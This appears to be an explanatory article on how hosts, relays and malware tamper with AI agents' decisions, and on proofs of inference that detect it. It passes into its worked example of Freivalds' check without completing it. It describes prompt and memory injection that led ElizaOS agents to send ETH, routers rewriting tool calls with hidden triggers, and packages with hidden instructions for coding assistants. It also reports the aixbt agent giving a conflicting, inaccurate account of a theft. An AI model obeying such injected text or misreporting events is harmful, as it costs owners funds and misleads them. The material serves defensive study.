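# Detecting tampering with AI decisions on the machine that runs them

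## What does it mean to tamper with an AI decision on the machine that runs it?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to decide what to do and then acts on the decision, for example by sending a payment. The model often runs on its provider's servers, while the program runs on another computer, perhaps the owner's laptop or a rented server. The program collects data, writes the request to the model, reads the response and turns it into an action. Whoever controls the computer running the program can alter any of these steps without changing the model.

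A *model call* is one request to the model and the answer it returns. The *host* is the computer that runs the agent's software, together with whoever controls it. A *local attacker* is anyone who controls part or all of the host, through malware, administrator rights or physical possession. The attacker need not be an intruder. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) treats the host itself as the main adversary. The paper notes that many deployed agents get both their model and their data from outside internet services, which often leaves the fairly light program on the host as the main target.

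For example, an agent might manage ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for an owner who wants to sell 10 ETH if the price drops below $2,000. The agent reads a price of $1,900 and prompts its model for a decision. The model outputs "sell 10 ETH". The agent then builds a transaction that sends 10 ETH to an exchange and gives the owner's address for the proceeds. It signs the transaction and submits it.

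Now suppose the price is really $2,400, so the right answer is to hold. Before the request goes out, the host changes 2,400 to 1,900. The model answers "sell 10 ETH", which is correct for the input it received, and the agent carries it out. This is *tampering before inference*, which covers any change to the data, memory or instructions that reach the model (inference is the model's run from input to answer). In *tampering after inference*, the host leaves the model's input alone. Suppose instead that the price really is $1,900. The model correctly answers "sell 10 ETH", and the host then replaces the owner's address with its own before the agent signs.

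In both cases the blockchain network receives a well-formed transaction with a valid signature. It has no copy of the price the agent read or the answer the model gave, so it can't check the transaction against either. Encrypting the connection to the model doesn't help, because encryption protects data travelling between two machines, and the host is one of them.

### What a signature shows

A blockchain is a record of accounts and balances that many computers maintain together under the same rules. A transaction is a signed instruction to change that record. The account holder signs it with a secret signing key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a single character of the transaction changes after signing, the check fails. One signing key controls an ordinary Ethereum account (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Web 4.0*), so anyone who has that key can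 spend everything in the account.

The check establishes only that somebody used this key on exactly these bytes. It doesn't show who that was or how the bytes came about. In the example, the signing key sits on the host. Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, pointed out that a malicious server can read the complete internal state of a program it runs, so the program cannot keep a key secret from it. A host that has copied the key can write and sign its own transaction without the agent, and the signature will be just as valid.

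Moving the key to a separate device, such as a smartcard, prevents an attacker from copying it, but the attacker can still tamper with decisions because the device signs whatever the host sends it. *Concepts against Man-in-the-Browser Attacks* (Gühring, 2006) describes the same problem in online banking. Passwords, one-time codes, smartcards and biometric checks all failed against the malware it describes, because they authenticate the user and the malware changes the transaction. Signatures on the agent's code are similarly limited. Grigor and colleagues note that these signatures tie a program to its publisher before it starts but guarantee nothing about its outputs once it is running on a hostile machine.

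### What a log protects

A natural next thought is to keep a record of every price and every answer, in a form that nobody can quietly rewrite. The tool for this is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. Publishing the hash of some data makes a *commitment*: the publisher can reveal the data later, anyone can recompute the hash, and any change in between will show. (For something as easy to guess as a price, the publisher should add a long random number before hashing, or a reader could simply try all the likely prices.)

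Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, used hashes to protect a log on a computer that an attacker might later take over. The computer starts with a secret key A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each new entry it does the following, slightly simplified:

- It computes a chain value, Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, entryⱼ), which depends on every entry so far.
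- It authenticates Yⱼ with the current key Aⱼ.
- It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and erases the old one.

An attacker who breaks in after entry *t* finds only the key for the next entry. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the attacker cannot forge earlier entries. The attacker can delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the gap at the next contact.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that neither this method nor any other security measure can protect log entries written after an attacker gains control of the machine, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. If the host was dishonest from the start, the log has no honest part to protect.

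*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) drops the assumption that the logging machine starts out honest. The untrusted logger must repeatedly prove to outside auditors that its newest commitment agrees with its earlier ones. Arranging the hashes in a tree keeps these proofs small. Showing that a given event is in a log of 80 million takes about 3 KB, while a simple hash chain might need 800 MB. The guarantee begins only once an event has correctly entered the log, so a malicious client can still insert garbage. Tampering also goes undetected if nobody audits the log.

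A log stored on a blockchain can still contain false entries. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (Wang, 2026), a study of fraud in company payments, describes an insider who approves a fraudulent payment and then logs it as approved by the fraud-detection model. The blockchain preserves the false entry like any other. Similarly, a log of the ETH sale would hold the line "price 1,900, answer: sell 10 ETH" intact and complete, but the price would be wrong.

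### Mobile agents and banking malware

Researchers met this problem well before language models. In the 1990s, many of them expected "mobile agents" to spread across the internet. These were small programs that would travel from one company's computer to the next, compare prices and perhaps buy something for their owner. Protecting the computers from malicious agents seemed manageable, but the reverse, known as the "malicious host" problem, looked close to impossible. In *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?*, Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle (2003) wrote that a host can do almost anything to a program it runs. In their view, a defence can't prevent attacks and can only make them useless, or at least detectable.

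*Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998) aims to detect tampering. Each host keeps a detailed log of the agent's operations and sends the owner a signed hash of it. If the owner becomes suspicious, they request the full log and rerun the program to see whether it matches. Claessens and colleagues thought that sending and checking the full logs would use a lot of resources, and added that methods of this kind do not stop a host from running the agent several times with different inputs. In a later variant from the University of Stuttgart, *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States*, the next host on the agent's route checks the previous host's work immediately, whether or not anyone suspects that host.

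In the same years, Sander and Tschudin instead tried to make a stolen agent useless. Their "undetachable signature" combines the signing operation with the owner's conditions, so that the agent carries no usable key. Claessens and colleagues describe a later version built on RSA, a standard signature method. The owner hashes her identity and her conditions into a number *h* and signs it with her private key *d*, which gives *k* = *h*^*d* (mod *n*). The agent carries *h* and *k*. A host with an offer hashes it into a number *x* and computes *h*^*x* and *k*^*x*. Since (*h*^*d*)^*x* equals (*h*^*x*)^*d*, the second number is a valid signature on the first, and the result contains both the offer and the owner's conditions. The host cannot sign an arbitrary message. In the ETH sale, this would defeat the swapped address if the owner had written her address into the conditions. It would not prevent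 the false price, because the owner allowed a sale of 10 ETH to the right address.

Mobile agents never became common, but the same attack appeared in online banking. In Gühring's description, a customer fills in a transfer, and when she submits it, a malicious browser extension stores her figures and replaces them with others. The bank carries out the altered transfer and returns a receipt. The extension puts the original figures back into the receipt before the browser displays it. Szydlowski, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Secure Input for Web Applications*, reported that criminals had used such programs against several Austrian banks that year, and that most victims suspected nothing. Schneier (2009), in *Malware that Forges Bank Statements*, discussed a program that also altered the account statement to hide the theft.

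The doctored receipt can also affect an agent's later decisions. If the host steals from a sale and then gives the agent a false balance, that balance goes into the next model call, so tampering after one inference also corrupts the input to the next.

### Finding out later and refusing in advance

In 2012 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, advised banks to assume that their customers' computers were infected, according to iTnews' *Euro security agency warns banks to consider user PCs infected*. The advice followed a campaign that had attempted or made at least £47 million in fraudulent transfers. If a bank cannot trust the customer's computer, it has to check the transfer itself, and Szydlowski and colleagues described a simple way to do this. The bank posts each customer a booklet of arithmetic problems. If a customer wants to pay account 980.243.276, but malware sends 276.173.862 instead,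 the bank might ask her to multiply the fourth and eighth digits of the account number and add 17. She gets 31, but the bank gets 23 from the number it received, so it does not execute the altered transfer.

By contrast, Schneier and Kelsey describe their secure log as a system for detecting manipulation after the fact. That can be enough when a bank can recall a payment or a court can order it returned. Blockchain transfers are hard to reverse, so an owner who discovers a fraudulent sale the next day may be unable to undo it.

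The blockchain can block a transfer if the ETH is held in a *vault contract*, a program on the blockchain that releases funds only under coded conditions. The agent's signature alone then no longer moves the ETH. Wang's payment system works similarly: the contract records the fraud model's score and pays only after the required managers have approved. But a vault's protection depends on the evidence it requires, and Wang concedes that an attacker who takes over the server with the fraud model can still submit false scores, though the attacker cannot hide having done so.

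That evidence has to come through the host, which may be lying. Cryptographers describe the situation with two roles, a *prover* that shows that a computation was done as stated and a *verifier* that checks this. Here the host is the prover and the vault contract can be the verifier. The property that makes the arrangement worth anything is *soundness*: a false statement passes the check only with negligible probability. Grigor and colleagues write it for agents roughly as

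Pr[ the host produces (*m*, *π*), *m* is not a genuine output of the agent, and the verifier accepts ] ≤ negl(*λ*)

where *m* is the claimed output, *π* the proof and *λ* a security parameter, comparable to the length of a key. "Negligible" means that the probability shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in *λ*. The bound holds for any host with realistic computing power. They also require completeness, which means that honest outputs always pass.

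Soundness covers only the statement being proved. A *proof of inference* is a cryptographic proof that a committed model gives a stated output on a stated input. With the false price, the statement "on the input 1,900 this model answers 'sell 10 ETH'" is still true, so the proof will pass. Nor does the proof show that selling was wise. The host can also always withhold the output, and Grigor and colleagues explicitly exclude suppressed and delayed outputs from their guarantee. A vault that can block a sale the model never ordered still cannot make the host submit one that it did.

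Claessens and colleagues suggested in 2003, before vault contracts existed, that a transaction signed by an agent might count as valid only if it was linked to a proof that the agent had run properly.

### What an AI model adds

The banks' remedy relied on a person who knew what she had meant to pay. An agent's owner usually doesn't know what the genuine decision was, because the owner left it to the model. That decision first exists as the model's answer to a call, and the host both sends the request and receives the answer.

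Checking the call also takes far more computation than checking a mobile agent's shopping program. Rerunning a short script takes very little, but a language model performs billions of operations for every word. Proofs that avoid a second run take even more computation. Xia and colleagues report just under 15 minutes to prove one full pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, and 150 seconds per token (a word or part of one) for a model with 8 billion. That may be too slow for an agent that trades on a moving price.

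Vigna's method works because an honest rerun of an ordinary program on the same inputs gives the same result. A language model commonly picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce "sell 10 ETH" now and "hold" a minute later. Getting "hold" on a second run therefore doesn't, by itself, show that anyone forged the first answer.

The inputs are also harder to check. A bank can validate a nine-digit account number with a checksum, but a request to a model may contain the owner's instructions, the agent's notes from last week and several news articles, all as ordinary text. The host could leave the price at $2,400 and add a sentence to the notes saying that the owner has decided to leave the market today. No rule about format would catch this, and a commitment to the altered notes is as valid as one to the originals.

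## Where can the tampering happen, and what cases are on record?

A sale of 10 ETH passes through about ten steps between the price feed and the blockchain, and an attacker can interfere at any of them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) describes automated decisions in general as a chain in which a user's intention becomes a program, and the program takes an input and produces an output. According to the paper, people may distrust any link, including whether the program ran on the intended inputs. An agent's chain has extra links because the agent keeps a memory, calls a model on someone else's computer and controls money. The model's answer also often contains a *tool call*, a structured instruction such as "transfer 10 ETH to this address", which the agent's program must extract and carry out.

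The access an attacker needs depends on the step they target. Malware that an owner installs by accident usually runs with the owner's rights, so it can open and change whatever the owner can, including the agent's settings, its memory files and often its signing key. An attacker with administrator control can also reach an agent that runs under a separate account, inspect the working memory of ordinary programs and switch off security software. Someone with physical possession of the machine can also access its disk and chips directly. A company that relays calls between the agent and the model provider has no access to the machine, but every request and answer passes through its servers.

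| Step | What an attacker could change | Access that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | The price, balance or news item, at its origin or on arrival | At the origin, control of the source or permission to post there; on arrival, malware with the user's rights |
| Stored memory | Notes, past conversations, records of earlier trades | Write access to the memory database; sometimes only a message to the agent |
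| Prompt assembly | The owner's instructions, and which material goes in or stays out | Malware with the user's rights, a poisoned software package, or a relay |
| Choice of model | A cheaper or more compliant model in place of the stated one; altered model files if the model runs locally | Write access to the settings or model files, or a relay |
| Sampling | The settings that control randomness, the number of attempts, and which attempt counts | Malware with the user's rights, or a relay |
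| Returned answer | Any part of the text | Malware with the user's rights, or a relay |
| Parsing into a tool call | The action, the amount, the address | Malware with the user's rights, or a poisoned package; a relay can rewrite the call before it arrives |
| Transaction building | The recipient, the amount, the contract that the transaction calls | Malware with the user's rights, or a poisoned package |
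| Display to the user | The figures on the confirmation page | Malware in the browser, or control of the website's code |
| Signing | The bytes that go to the key, or who holds the key | Malware with the user's rights if the key is on the host; for a key in a separate device, control of what the device receives |

Someone with administrator control could change anything on the host, and a company that rents out the server has that control from the start. The lowest level of access is enough to tamper with most agents. Physical possession matters once the owner has moved the key, or the whole agent, into protected hardware.

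The display step only protects owners who look at it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) distinguishes systems in which an agent only prepares a transaction from systems in which it signs without asking. A person who signs can still catch a swapped address if the screen shows the transaction accurately, but nobody checks the screen when the agent signs.

Strangers can still do harm after a transaction is signed, because pending transactions are often public. Algithami describes traders who watch them and place their own orders around other people's. These traders need no access to the agent and falsify nothing, so checking the agent's decision can't reveal them.

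### What VET assumes about the host

VET, a framework by Grigor and colleagues, has three parties: an agent with a declared configuration, the host that runs it, and a verifier who receives an output together with its proof. They assume the host is fully malicious and may replace the model, change inputs, invent outputs, hold outputs back or show only the ones it likes. They also assume it is "computationally bounded", meaning it can't break standard cryptography, for instance by forging a signature. The verifier follows the rules but may try to extract the host's private prompts or its API keys (the passwords it uses for online services), so the proofs have to hide those.

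The threat model rests on four assumptions:

- Standard cryptography, such as signatures and hash functions, is secure against both the host and the verifier.
- Every outside service that the configuration names, including the model provider and the price feed, behaves as specified. VET doesn't cover a faulty service, or one that colludes with the host or the verifier.
- Nobody promises delivery, so the guarantees apply only to results that eventually arrive.
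- The host has a timing advantage. It may see outputs before the verifier does, delay them and change their order.

A host could profit from the timing advantage. If an agent that manages a large fund decides to sell, the host can sell its own holdings first and then pass on the genuine decision. Grigor and colleagues therefore distinguish authenticating outputs, which they think VET achieves, from a stronger goal they call host-independent autonomy. That goal would also require that the host cannot significantly influence the agent by covert means such as timing or suppression. They leave it to future work.

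VET's assumption that services are honest is a strong one for agents that reach their model through a relay. If the declared configuration names the relay as the model service, VET assumes the relay is honest, so its guarantee doesn't cover a relay that rewrites answers. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, treat the relay's operator as the attacker. The operator controls the relay's machine, reads and writes its databases and decides which upstream account serves each request. Like VET, they assume that the model and its provider are honest, but their safeguard also depends on a checking program on the client's side, where VET places its attacker.

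### Prompt injection and false memories

In a *prompt injection*, the attacker writes instructions somewhere the agent will read them, such as a web page or a social media reply, hoping the model obeys. The attacker controls only that content. A hostile host can insert the same instructions, but can also delete the owner's warnings, fabricate a history or ignore the model's answer.

The two attacks also look different to a verifier. Suppose an agent reads a malicious reply on the social network X and sends money because of it. The reply was on X, the model did answer "send", and the transaction matches the answer. A proof of each step would pass, because nobody tampered with anything on the host. Defending against this attack means making the model harder to fool or restricting what it may do.

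Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, put both attacks into one formula. At time *t* the model decides on the basis of a context

*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ)

where *p*ₜ is what users have typed, *d*ₜ is outside data, *k* is fixed knowledge and *h*ₜ is the stored history of interactions. The attacker adds some content δ to one of these, and succeeds if the altered context makes the attacker's chosen action likely. Adding δ to *p*ₜ or *d*ₜ is prompt injection. Adding it to *h*ₜ is memory injection, which can happen in two ways. An attacker with write access to the memory database can insert the false entry directly, which is tampering before inference. An attacker without any access can send the agent a message that it then stores by itself.

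Patlan and colleagues tried all of this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. They estimated that ElizaOS bots managed over $25 million in total. The framework keeps private keys away from the model, but the model still decides when to call the function that spends money. The researchers gave an agent an X account and a wallet on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network, and replied to it with a request for 0.001 ETH. The agent paid, and it also paid real money when they repeated the request on the main Ethereum network.

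The researchers stopped this attack by wrapping outside content in tags and telling the model to treat anything inside them as untrusted data. But if the owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences they tried on X blocked the malicious request. ElizaOS kept the conversation history from all users and platforms in one database and fed it back to the model, so a similar transfer already in the history made the malicious one look normal.

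For the memory attack, the researchers sent an agent a message on Discord containing an invented conversation in the format of ElizaOS's own records, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored everything. When a user on X later asked it to transfer ETH, it sent the test coins to the researchers' address. In a further experiment, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into the database of an agent for the Cosmos group of blockchains. When a user then requested a transfer on a test network and named the recipient, the agent paid the researchers instead, although nobody had sent it malicious text during that request. Patlan and colleagues consider direct database access harder to obtain but feasible, because many ElizaOS bots keep their memory in online storage.

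In all these experiments, a model made the wrong decision after reading false or hostile text. If the agent had published a commitment to its memory before the Cosmos experiment, its memory would no longer have matched the commitment after the entry was inserted. This check would have missed the other memory attack, the Discord message, because the agent had stored that message in the ordinary way.

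To measure how often such attacks work, the same group built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 564 injections and 135 multi-step tasks such as trading, staking and voting. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, using the same core malicious strings for prompt injection and memory injection. Prompt injection almost never succeeded against Sonnet 3.7, while memory injection still worked 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model in the test. Security warnings in the prompt substantially reduced the success of prompt injection but helped much less against memory injection.

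These models are old, and the percentages are probably a poor guide to current ones. The benchmark also puts the false memory into the prompt by hand, so it measures only what happens after an attacker has planted one. After the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on examples of memory injection, the attack's success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7% on a set of 31 single-step tasks. But a host that can write to the memory can usually change the model's answer as well, and training can't prevent that.

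### The aixbt theft

Aixbt, an AI agent that commented on cryptocurrency markets, had its own token and a wallet it used to build model portfolios. On 18 March 2025, someone stole ETH from that wallet. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts the loss at 55.5 ETH, or about $106,200, and the time of the break-in at 2:00 a.m. UTC.

Accounts of how it happened conflict. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the maintainer, who posts as 0rxbt, blamed unauthorised access to the agent's dashboard and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. From the dashboard, the attacker queued two malicious replies that led to the transfer. However, the agent's own account on X posted that it had been "baited" into sending the money. Protos' *'AI' crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* noted the contradiction and added that the agent seemed to give the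 wrong total, 30 ETH. The agent later stopped saying it had been baited and promised better security after a server migration.

The maintainer's version is more plausible than the agent's, although a maintainer has reasons to prefer it, since a stolen login damages a product's reputation less than a model that can be tricked. A language model that posts about a theft from its own wallet may have no information beyond what people are saying online. If the maintainer is right, this was host tampering, and the attacker needed only remote access to a control panel. Even then, it isn't clear whether the attacker tampered with the agent's input or its output. The maintainer spoke of malicious *replies*, which could mean text sent in the agent's name without any model call. The AI Incident Database describes fraudulent *prompts* telling the agent to transfer the funds, which would be tampering before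 inference. When The Block reported the theft, nobody had published a detailed technical explanation.

### Relays that rewrite the answer

Many agents send their calls to a *router*, a service that passes requests on to one of several model providers. Routers let a developer use many models with one key, often at a lower price or from a country that a provider doesn't serve. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider, so the router holds every request and answer in readable form. Xie and colleagues note that the agent can't tell from outside whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

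In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured what routers do with this position. They bought 28 routers from online shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the paper, the researchers opened an account with each router, connected a coding agent in an isolated test environment, gave it realistic tasks and executed every tool call that came back. They watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. They counted a router as malicious only if it had replaced part of a tool call with an attacker-controlled command or software package. They also let planted credentials pass through the routers to see whether anybody would use them.

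One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Seventeen free routers led to the use of an Amazon cloud credential that the researchers had planted, and one router took ETH from a wallet whose private key they had planted. The wallet held less than $50. Of the nine routers that injected code, two hid their behaviour. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and the other interfered only with certain programming projects in which the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A short test would have found nothing wrong with either, and other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never activated.

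These figures don't give a rate for routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The study also offers little direct evidence about payments, since the rewritten calls affected software commands and the wallet was drained through key theft. Still, a router that can replace a command in a tool call could replace the recipient of a transfer in the same way. These are recorded cases of tampering after inference with real services in the path, and the models did not cause it.

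An honest router can also pass traffic to a dishonest one. Resellers buy access from other resellers, so a request may pass through four companies when the client chose only the first. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected relays, and other operators soon began sending traffic through them. This traffic amounted to about 2 billion tokens and included 99 credentials in 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay could have sent it any command.

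The researchers then connected four public agent frameworks, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to a malicious router they had built for testing. None checked whether an answer had changed on the way. Tool calls with altered commands always arrived in a form the framework accepted as valid, although a permission prompt or a restricted environment might still have stopped some of them. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) points out that a coding agent's answer may contain file edits and shell commands, so tampering with it can damage the project as well as mislead the developer.

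Client-side defences are limited. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that allows only approved websites and packages. It blocked every attack sample that they generated themselves and wrongly stopped 1.0% of harmless commands. In a simple follow-up test, an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. Software that looks for suspicious tool calls flagged 89% of the plain injections but only about half of the more careful ones. Keeping a log helps establish the damage afterwards. None of these defences can prove that the router left the provider's answer unchanged. Liu and colleagues propose that providers sign their answers, but they found no major provider that did so.

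Outside attackers can also compromise routers, as one did in March 2026 with LiteLLM, an open-source router that many teams run themselves. Liu and colleagues cite the attack as a large-scale example of the same danger, because whoever controls the router's software could rewrite every tool call that passes through.

Model substitution is harder to document. Allen and colleagues write that it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim to run. A router could send a request to a cheaper model and return the answer under the expensive model's name. The client could tell almost nothing about which model was used from a single short answer such as "sell" or "hold".

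### The altered signing page at Bybit

The largest recorded loss at any of these steps involved no AI model. On 21 February 2025, attackers took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, including 401,347 ETH. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs the theft. Bybit kept the money in a contract that released funds only after at least three authorised people signed. The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet}.

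The attackers compromised the laptop of a developer at Safe, the company behind the website, on 4 February, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. The security firm Sygnia also pointed to a Safe developer's machine in an interim report, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). From that laptop, the attackers added code to the website that behaved normally for everyone except Bybit, so they didn't need to break into Bybit's computers.

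When a Bybit signer approved what looked like a routine internal transfer, the code saved the original transaction and sent a different one to be signed. It then put the original details back next to the new signature, so that the next signer would also see the routine transfer. The signatures authorised a change to the wallet contract that gave the attackers control of it. Once the attackers had enough signatures, they submitted the transaction themselves. The contract accepted it because it checked only the signatures, not who submitted them.

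The same trick had worked against online banking customers in 2007. BlockSec (2026) reports that Bybit's signers had the extra safeguard of signing with separate Ledger devices, but those devices received the altered transaction. Rivas and colleagues show such a transaction next to a genuine one in a common browser wallet. Both consist largely of long codes, and the important difference is a single field that gives the type of operation. Even that field might not have alarmed the signers, because Bybit had deliberately used the same type in January. Requiring several people to sign didn't help much either, since they all relied on the same website.

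The Bybit case shows that "host" has to include the code a machine loads from other companies. The tampering would have worked even if the signers' own computers had been free of malware, because their browsers ran code from a compromised company. An agent's program likewise depends on code from many suppliers. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler contract, built only for the transfers Bybit made, would have allowed a readable display and might have prevented the theft. An independent service that checked each transaction against fixed rules might also have prevented it.

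A more recent attack targeted the same steps on users' own machines. *Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a supposed trading agent that installed malware called Needle Stealer. The malware replaced cryptocurrency wallets in the victim's browser with fake copies that sent the wallet password to the attackers. The AI agent was only bait, and the attack did not change any model's decision.

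### Developers who impersonate their agents

The attackers at Bybit came from outside, but the fully malicious host that VET considers could also be the agent's own developer. Grigor and colleagues write that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain, and that others allegedly manipulated outputs to advertise tokens or authorise salary payments. Their evidence consists of posts on X from 2024, which are weak support for accusations of fraud. One post presents evidence from the logging system of an agent called raiba ai that a developer had written messages in its name. The paper does not give the amounts of money involved.

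Outsiders would find it hard to get better evidence. A developer who controls the agent's social media account and its log can write a post and record it as the model's, and everyone else would see the same post either way. Developers have a motive to do this because people pay for what they believe are an agent's own words. The investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an agent known for its odd philosophical posts on X, and Patlan and colleagues put its portfolio at $37.5 million in December 2024. If a developer secretly wrote such an agent's posts, people who bought a token praised in them would have relied on the developer's recommendation, believing it was the model's.

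The usual computer security advice also doesn't help in this case. Strong passwords and clean software keep intruders out of a host, but they don't protect an investor in somebody else's agent from the host itself.

### Malware on agents' machines in 2026

Several attacks in 2026 reached the computers on which people build or run agents. Most of the reports describe stolen secrets rather than altered decisions. An attacker who has copied a signing key can spend the money directly and has no reason to interfere with the model. If owners move their funds into vault contracts, changing the model's decisions may become the easier way to steal, and the same malware would often have enough access to do it.

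Attackers targeted OpenClaw, a popular program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, several times early in the year. In February, malware stole one user's OpenClaw files, which contained cryptographic keys and an access token for the user's AI models, according to the security company Hudson Rock, quoted in Security Affairs' *Hackers steal OpenClaw configuration in emerging AI agent threat*. OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026) reports that attackers also uploaded hundreds of malicious "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do, to OpenClaw's marketplace, and that agents using them downloaded and ran malware. A flaw called ClawJacked let a malicious website take control of an agent on the visitor's own computer. OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026) says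 that attackers exploited the flaw before the developers fixed it, but both OECD entries rest on AI-generated summaries, so that detail needs some caution.

In February 2026, somebody added a malicious package that posed as a validation tool to the code of an autonomous trading agent. The package stole secrets and gave attackers access to funds in wallets. It was part of a campaign that researchers at the security company ReversingLabs named PromptMink. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus model was listed as co-author of the change, so a model may have helped to let the malware in. The report doesn't describe any change to the agent's trading decisions. Later versions of the malware also installed login keys, which would let the attackers come back to the machine. With that access, they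 could alter any step in the table that takes place on it.

Some packages combined malware with prompt injection. The TrapDoor campaign, which the security firm Socket detected in May 2026, spread through 34 packages aimed mainly at cryptocurrency and AI developers. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Developers Under Siege As 'TrapDoor' Malware Hits Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the packages stole wallet data and cloud credentials and contained hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. The instructions presented the search for secrets as a routine security scan, in the hope that the assistant would carry it out.

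The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) reports that in October 2026, packages from a fake start-up programme called Apex Accelerator installed malware and redirected AI agents' requests to services the attackers controlled. This puts a hostile relay in the path of an agent whose owner never chose to use one. The attacker can then read each prompt and return any answer. The article reports no case in which a false answer moved money.

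Choosing software carefully doesn't rule out such an attack. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's package for building agents, which had about 190,000 downloads a month. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the added code ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened the agent framework. It searched for passwords and access tokens in files and in up to 300 other running programs. Both versions still used the framework's genuine core, so agents built with it kept working as usual.

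## How does a proof of inference expose a changed input, model or output?

A compromised agent can keep working as usual, so its owner has to check each answer as well as the machine that produced it. To make this possible, whoever runs the model attaches a file called a proof of inference to the answer, and anyone can check that file on an ordinary computer. If the host or a relay then changes the answer, the proof no longer matches it.

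The claim to prove is an equation:

*y* = *f*(*W*, *x*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the output, *W* is the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and *f* is the procedure that computes the output from the weights and input. The proof lets an owner check that *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*) without the weights or the hardware she would need to compute *f*(*W*, *x*) herself.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so *f* also has to specify how the model picks each token and when it stops. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes an open-source proof system whose claim covers both. The claim contains the prompt, the answer, a commitment to the weights, the rule for picking tokens, a maximum length and a random number from the client. The client's number determines the model's random choices, so the host can't choose a draw that suits it. Without the stopping rule,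 the beginning of any valid answer would also be valid, and a host could cut "sell 10 ETH if the price stays below $1,950 for an hour" down to "sell 10 ETH".

### Committing to the weights

Proof systems use a commitment that binds the prover to one set of weights. It also lets the prover reveal a single value computed from those weights and prove that the value is correct. A plain hash would also bind the prover to the weights, but a verifier would need the whole weights file to use it.

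Sable does this with an error-correcting code. It treats a column of up to 2²³ weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at twice as many points. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than half of those points, so changing a single weight changes more than half of the list. Sable hashes the lists into a tree, and each proof reveals the entries at 153 random places, so a prover that used other weights would almost certainly get caught.

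The verifier has to get the commitment from someone other than the host. Otherwise the host could commit to a different model and attach valid proofs to that model's answers. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files.

### Turning the network into exact arithmetic

Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so 256 + 1 − 256 gives 0 while 256 − 256 + 1 gives 1. The order in which graphics processors add numbers depends partly on how many requests they handle at once. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers, and occasionally a different token.

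An exact proof requires an exactly defined function, so Solberg replaces the original model with an integer version. This version rounds the inputs of each matrix product to whole numbers between −127 and 127 and defines every later rounding step precisely.

The proof system then works in a *finite field*, which means it keeps only the remainder of each result after division by a prime number *p*. Every result stays below *p*, and division by anything except zero still works. Sable uses *p* = 2,130,706,433. The examples below use *p* = 101.

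### Freivalds' check

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, typically of a table of intermediate results by a table of weights. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check such a product without repeating the multiplication. If a prover claims that *C* = *AB*, the verifier picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether *A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

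Let *A* have the rows (3, 5) and (2, 7), and let *B* have the rows (4, 1) and (6, 9). Their product *C* has the rows (42, 48) and (50, 65). Suppose the verifier draws *r* = (17, 58). Modulo 101:

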